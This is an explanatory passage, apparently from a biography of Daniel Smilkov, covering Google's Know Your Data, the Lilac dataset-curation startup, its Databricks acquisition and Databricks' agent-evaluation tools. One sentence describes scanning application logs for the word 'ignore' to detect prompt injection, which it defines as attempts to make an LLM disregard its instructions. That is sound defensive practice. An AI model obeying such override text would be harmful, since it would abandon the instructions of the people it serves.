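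Google's *LiteRT for Web with LiteRT.js* explains how developers can switch the model to the new runtime and keep TensorFlow.js for preparing inputs and handling outputs. Virtualization Review's *Google Pushes AI Inference Out of the Cloud and Into the Browser* (2026) notes that some model operations may not work on every kind of hardware. LiteRT.js is also designed to run finished models, so it doesn't replace the in-browser training that set deeplearn.js apart.

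Other tools have also made importing models easier. A model from PyTorch, a rival to TensorFlow, has to go through two intermediate formats to reach TensorFlow.js, but needs one conversion for LiteRT.js. With PyTorch's *ExecuTorch WebGPU* (2026), released in November, developers can run PyTorch models on the GPU in a browser without converting them to another framework's format.

### Know Your Data

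In May 2021 PAIR released Know Your Data, a website for inspecting the image datasets that researchers use to train and test models. According to Product Hunt, it had 71 datasets at launch. Neurohive reported that the tool was meant to help users check for corrupted images or labels, sensitive content, and gaps or imbalances in a dataset.

Users can filter and group the images by any label that came with the dataset, such as a word in a caption. The tool also adds labels from Cloud Vision, Google's image-recognition service, so they can search for things that nobody annotated. A trained model generates these extra labels, so some may be wrong.

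The most distinctive feature is a table of which labels occur together more or less often than chance would predict. If 300 of 1,000 captions contain a male word and 40 contain "attractive", chance predicts

1,000 × 0.30 × 0.04 = 12

captions with both. If there are only three, the ratio of actual to expected is 0.25. Clicking on a pair brings up the images behind it.

In *A Dataset Exploration Case Study with Know Your Data*, Díaz and Denton (2021) used the table to examine COCO Captions, a set of over 300,000 images with five human-written captions each. "Attractive" appeared with "male", "man" or "boy" 12 times, against about 60 expected by chance, a ratio of 0.2. With "female", "woman" or "girl", the ratio was 2.62. "Cooking" and "shopping" were associated more with women than with men, while "skateboarding" and "surfing" were associated more with men.

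The finding about "attractive" reflects the caption writers as much as the people pictured. Díaz and Denton point out that adding more pictures of men would not fix the problem, and suggest better guidelines for caption writers.

Word counts can also mislead. "Old" and "running" appeared together less often than chance predicted, which might suggest that the dataset lacks active older people. When Díaz and Denton opened the images that did match, they found no older people but several locomotives, because the table had counted old trains that were running.

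Know Your Data seems to have been active only briefly. Ecosyste.ms lists its code repository as archived, with the last change in October 2022. But according to its GitHub description, the repository held only the website and user documentation, so archiving it doesn't prove that Google shut down the tool.

Smilkov's exact role in Know Your Data is unclear. Díaz and Denton, who did the COCO analysis with Alex Hanna, thank him and Thorat, among others, for contributing to the post and reviewing it, but the acknowledgment doesn't specify what he built. It is also weak evidence that he was turning from models to data, especially since Immersion and the Embedding Projector were already tools for exploring data. He and Thorat next left Google to found the dataset startup Lilac, which is a clearer sign of that turn.

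## Founding Lilac and joining Databricks

Smilkov and Thorat left Google in 2023 and founded Lilac, a Boston startup that made a tool for people working with large language models to explore and clean text datasets.

Lilac's code repository dates from 23 March 2023, according to RepositoryStats' *databricks / lilac*. According to Thorat, the venture capital firm Haystack invested $400,000 for 5% of the company, which implies a value of $8 million. The founders worked for about six months before releasing the tool. In October 2023 they tried and failed to raise more money. Lilac's first engineer, who had joined around that time, later described the company in *Leaving Databricks to Build an LLM-First Company* (2025) as still "pre-seed" when it was sold.

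In January 2024 the founders launched Lilac Garden, a hosted service that ran the slower calculations on powerful GPUs. In their launch statement on Product Hunt's *Lilac Garden* page, they predicted that the next advances in AI would depend on better data, which people and automatic methods would have to improve together. The company was still signing people up for a pilot, and Thorat says that charging was only a plan, although news coverage described Garden as a paid service. Lilac may therefore have had little or no revenue.

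Even so, the founders had three term sheets (outlines of proposed deals) in early 2024. On 19 March, Databricks announced that it had bought Lilac.

### From loading a dataset to exporting it

Lilac's showcase was OpenOrca, a public dataset of 4.3 million examples for fine-tuning (training an existing LLM further on a smaller set of examples). Each example pairs a question or instruction with an answer. According to Forgather's *Open-Orca Finetune*, the answers come from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and many of them explain their reasoning step by step. A model trained on these answers will pick up their patterns, good or bad, so a developer would want to know what they contain. Reading them all at ten seconds each would take about 500 days without a break.

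The developer starts Lilac on their own computer, opens it in a browser and loads the dataset from a file or from Hugging Face, a site where people share datasets and models. They then run "signals", calculations that add a new column to the data. One signal identifies the language of each text. Another looks for email addresses, phone numbers, IP addresses and secrets such as passwords.

A third signal finds near-duplicates. Checking every pair of texts in OpenOrca would take about nine trillion comparisons, so Lilac uses a standard shortcut called MinHash with locality-sensitive hashing. MinHash cuts each text into short overlapping pieces, turns each piece into a number with a scrambling function, and keeps only the smallest number. The chance that two texts have the same smallest number equals their similarity, which is the fraction of their distinct pieces that appear in both. Repeating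 this with, say, 100 scrambling functions gives each text a list of 100 numbers.

The second part of the method splits each list into, say, 20 groups of five. Two texts count as possible duplicates only if they agree on all five numbers in at least one group. Suppose two texts have 100 pieces each and share 90 of them. Together they have 110 different pieces, so their similarity is 90/110, or about 0.82. The probability that they agree on any one group is 0.82⁵, or about 0.37, and the probability that they agree on at least one of the 20 is above 99.9%. For two texts with a similarity of 0.2, the probability of agreeing on at least one group is only about 0.6%. The computer can find the matches by sorting texts into buckets, without comparing most of the nine trillion pairs.

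Next, the developer might search the data by keyword or by meaning. To search by meaning, Lilac computes an embedding of each passage, the same kind of list of numbers that the Embedding Projector draws, and finds the passages whose embeddings are closest to the query's.

Sometimes this isn't precise enough. Suppose the developer wants to find answers in which GPT-4 declined to help. A search for "I can't help with that" might also return fictional dialogue in which one character refuses another. The developer can create a "concept" by marking some real refusals as positive examples and the dialogue as negative ones. Lilac learns to tell the two apart, and the developer can then search the whole dataset for the concept.

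A concept's accuracy depends on its examples. In the README, the introductory guide to the code, Lilac demonstrates a "spam" concept with one normal sentence and two strings of random characters. A classifier trained on those three examples would probably find gibberish but miss a well-written advertisement.

Signals and searches are most useful to a developer who already knows what to look for, while clustering helps a developer find out what a dataset contains. Lilac groups similar texts, and an LLM gives each group a title. SiliconANGLE's *Databricks acquires AI dataset management startup Lilac* (2024) gives the example of a dataset that turns out to be two-thirds book summaries and one-third maths questions. A team building a model to summarise books could then remove the maths questions.

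Lilac grouped OpenOrca into over 36,000 clusters, averaging about 120 examples each. Reading just the cluster titles at one second each would take ten hours, so the online demo also sorts the clusters into broader categories. The titles can mislead, as Know Your Data's word counts could, so the developer still needs to read some of a cluster before deleting it.

Finally, the developer labels the data, edits it and exports the result. A label can apply to a single example or to everything that matches a filter. The README's example labels every text under 1,000 characters "short". In OpenOrca, a filter like this would catch careless answers, but also good answers to questions that need only one word, so it's safer to review the labeled examples before deleting any.

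Developers could also use Lilac on the logs of a working application. LangChain, which makes tools for building LLM applications, published a guide to this, *Analyze LangSmith Datasets with Lilac*. It shows how to check users' inputs and the LLM's outputs for source code, and then search the inputs for the word "ignore". That word is common in prompt injection, where someone tries to make an LLM disregard its instructions.

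### Does this kind of curation help?

Lilac advertised that Garden could cluster and title a million texts in 20 minutes. At that rate, OpenOrca would take about an hour and a half. The company also claimed that Garden could cluster data more than 100 times faster than the user's own device. That speedup must depend heavily on the device, since clustering can be impractical without a powerful GPU or a lot of memory, according to the README.

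The company also claimed that removing duplicates, personal information and "obscure content" makes training cheaper and quicker. That is almost certainly true, because a smaller dataset takes less time to train on. The effect on the model's quality is less certain. SiliconANGLE reported that removing unnecessary items makes a model's answers more accurate, but cited no experiment.

Experiments with LLMs trained on differently filtered web text have found that using a trained model to choose the documents can improve the resulting LLM considerably. But those filters run automatically over far more text than anyone could browse, so the experiments don't show that a developer will get a better model by using Lilac. Removing obscure content seems especially risky, because a rare example may be the only one the model can learn a particular fact or skill from.

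A fair test would train the same LLM separately on the original dataset, the curated one, and a third version with the same number of examples removed at random. The third version is needed because OpenOrca may be so repetitive that random removal would do no harm either, in which case the developer's careful choices would not explain the result. The README includes no such test.

Other companies used Lilac, which is better evidence of its value. The README lists Cohere, which develops LLMs, and Databricks as users. Databricks said in a statement quoted in Pulse 2.0's *Databricks Acquires Lilac To Shape AI Products With Better Data* that its Mosaic AI team had been curating data with Lilac for the past year. Databricks had reason to praise a company it had just bought, but its staff had chosen the tool well before the purchase.

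### The sale

Databricks sells a platform on which companies store and analyse their data. In June 2023 it had paid $1.3 billion for MosaicML, which made tools for training AI models. TechTarget's *Databricks acquisition of Lilac targets GenAI development* counts Lilac as Databricks' fourth purchase in nine months aimed at generative AI. The companies did not disclose the price of Lilac.

Databricks executives said that all of Lilac's technology would become part of the Mosaic AI tools, according to VentureBeat. Customers would use it to check their LLMs' outputs, including for bias and toxicity, and to prepare training data. But Kevin Petrie, an analyst at Eckerson Group, told TechTarget that Databricks appeared to be "buying talent and IP more than a market-ready product". Chris Hecht, who runs corporate development at Databricks, told TechTarget that the company considers a startup's culture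 and people before its technology.

The code's history fits Petrie's view. Lilac's developers published 51 releases in less than a year, the last on 29 February 2024. Ecosyste.ms' *Lilac* dates the last code change to 19 March, the day of the announcement. Work on the open-source tool seems to have stopped that day, though Databricks may have reused parts of Lilac in its own products.

Databricks also said that each founder had "spent a decade at Google" developing data-quality systems. This overstates Smilkov's experience. He completed his MIT thesis in 2014 and left Google in 2023, so he was there for about nine years at most, unless Databricks was counting an earlier internship. Much of his published work from those years was on subjects other than data quality, such as SmoothGrad and TensorFlow.js. TechTarget gave the figure as "more than a decade" and reported that Lilac had not raised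 any venture capital, which conflicts with Thorat's account of the Haystack investment.

### A difficult first year

Smilkov, Thorat and their first engineer joined Databricks' Agent Quality team, which helps customers test and improve AI agents. An agent is an LLM application that can use tools, such as a calculator or a database search, to produce an answer.

The engineer left after a year and wrote critically about the experience in *Leaving Databricks to Build an LLM-First Company*. Databricks was used to developing products over years. Before releasing even a "public preview", a team had to work out matters such as access controls, legal compliance and compatibility with later versions. Meanwhile, the usual way of building an LLM application kept changing, from fine-tuning to retrieval, which supplies the LLM with relevant documents, and then to tools. The Agent Quality team kept preparing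 features for release without being sure that customers wanted them. It dropped many of the ideas it had polished and had to keep supporting others that were out of date.

The engineer also thought the team was good at building a different kind of infrastructure than this product needed. Things improved after Databricks' leaders introduced a faster process for beta releases. By May 2025 the team had released a beta for recording and monitoring what agents do, which the engineer considered the right project.

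This is one engineer's view, and the engineer admitted to being a poor fit for Databricks' culture. But the engineer still owned shares and was very optimistic about the company's business, so had little to gain from exaggerating. The essay doesn't identify the wasted features or describe Smilkov's part in the work.

### Testing agents

Smilkov's own contribution is easier to see in a Databricks blog post, *Introducing Enhanced Agent Evaluation*, which presents new tools for checking whether an agent works. He is the second of five authors, after Peter and before Thorat. The post probably dates from early 2025, because it lists monitoring as an upcoming feature, and the engineer described the monitoring beta as the team's latest release that May.

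The tools rely on traces, which are step-by-step records of what an LLM application did while answering one request, including which tools it used and what they returned. In the post's main example, a company has already released an agent that answers questions about Databricks. The developer turns traces from real use into a set of test questions.

Some of the tests are guidelines in plain English. The developer might write that the agent must refuse to discuss prices, and a second LLM, called a judge, checks every answer against this rule. Other tests are short Python functions, which Peter and colleagues call custom metrics. A function can examine the whole trace as well as the answer. For an agent that writes database queries, a function could run each query on a test database to see whether the query works.

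The tests in the example revealed three faults. The agent multiplied when it should have added. It gave an irrelevant answer about Spark, a data-processing system, because its documents didn't cover the question. It also answered questions about prices. The first fault shows why the trace matters. If the question had been 2 + 2, multiplying would have given the right answer, and a test that checked only answers would have missed the mistake.

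To fix the agent, the developer gives it a tool for addition and a document about the latest version of Spark, changes its instructions to discourage answers about prices, and reruns the same tests. People who know the subject then review the corrected answers in a web app, where they can rate an answer, write the one they expected, or propose a new guideline. The developer adds their responses to the test set and can use the same questions to check whether a later version of the agent has broken something that used to work.

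Each kind of test has its own weaknesses. The judge is an LLM and can be wrong, especially about vague rules. One of the post's sample guidelines requires answers to be "professional", which two people could interpret differently. A rule that product comparisons must include a table is much easier to apply. Code is more reliable, but it can only check what the developer thought to write down, and a database query that runs without errors may still fetch the wrong records. Experts can catch such mistakes, but they can't read every trace. Passing the tests after a fix also shows only that the agent can handle questions the developer already knew about.

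Peter and colleagues claim "best-in-class accuracy" for Databricks' built-in judges but give no figures. They also quote a director at the manufacturer Lippert, who says the tools sped up the company's route to launch by 50%. Customer praise in a vendor's announcement is weak evidence, and the director doesn't explain how Lippert measured the gain.

### Lilac's code and Smilkov's last known role

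In March 2025 Lilac had 1,022 stars on GitHub, which users give to projects they like, and 88 unresolved issues, according to RepositoryStats. Databricks archived its *Lilac* repository on 25 July 2025, making it read-only. In November 2026 the Python Package Index still offered version 0.3.9, released in February 2024. The code has an open-source licence, so anyone can copy it and continue developing it.

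Smilkov's last documented role is at Databricks, where he worked in early 2025, according to the agent-evaluation post. It is unclear whether he still worked there in late 2026.
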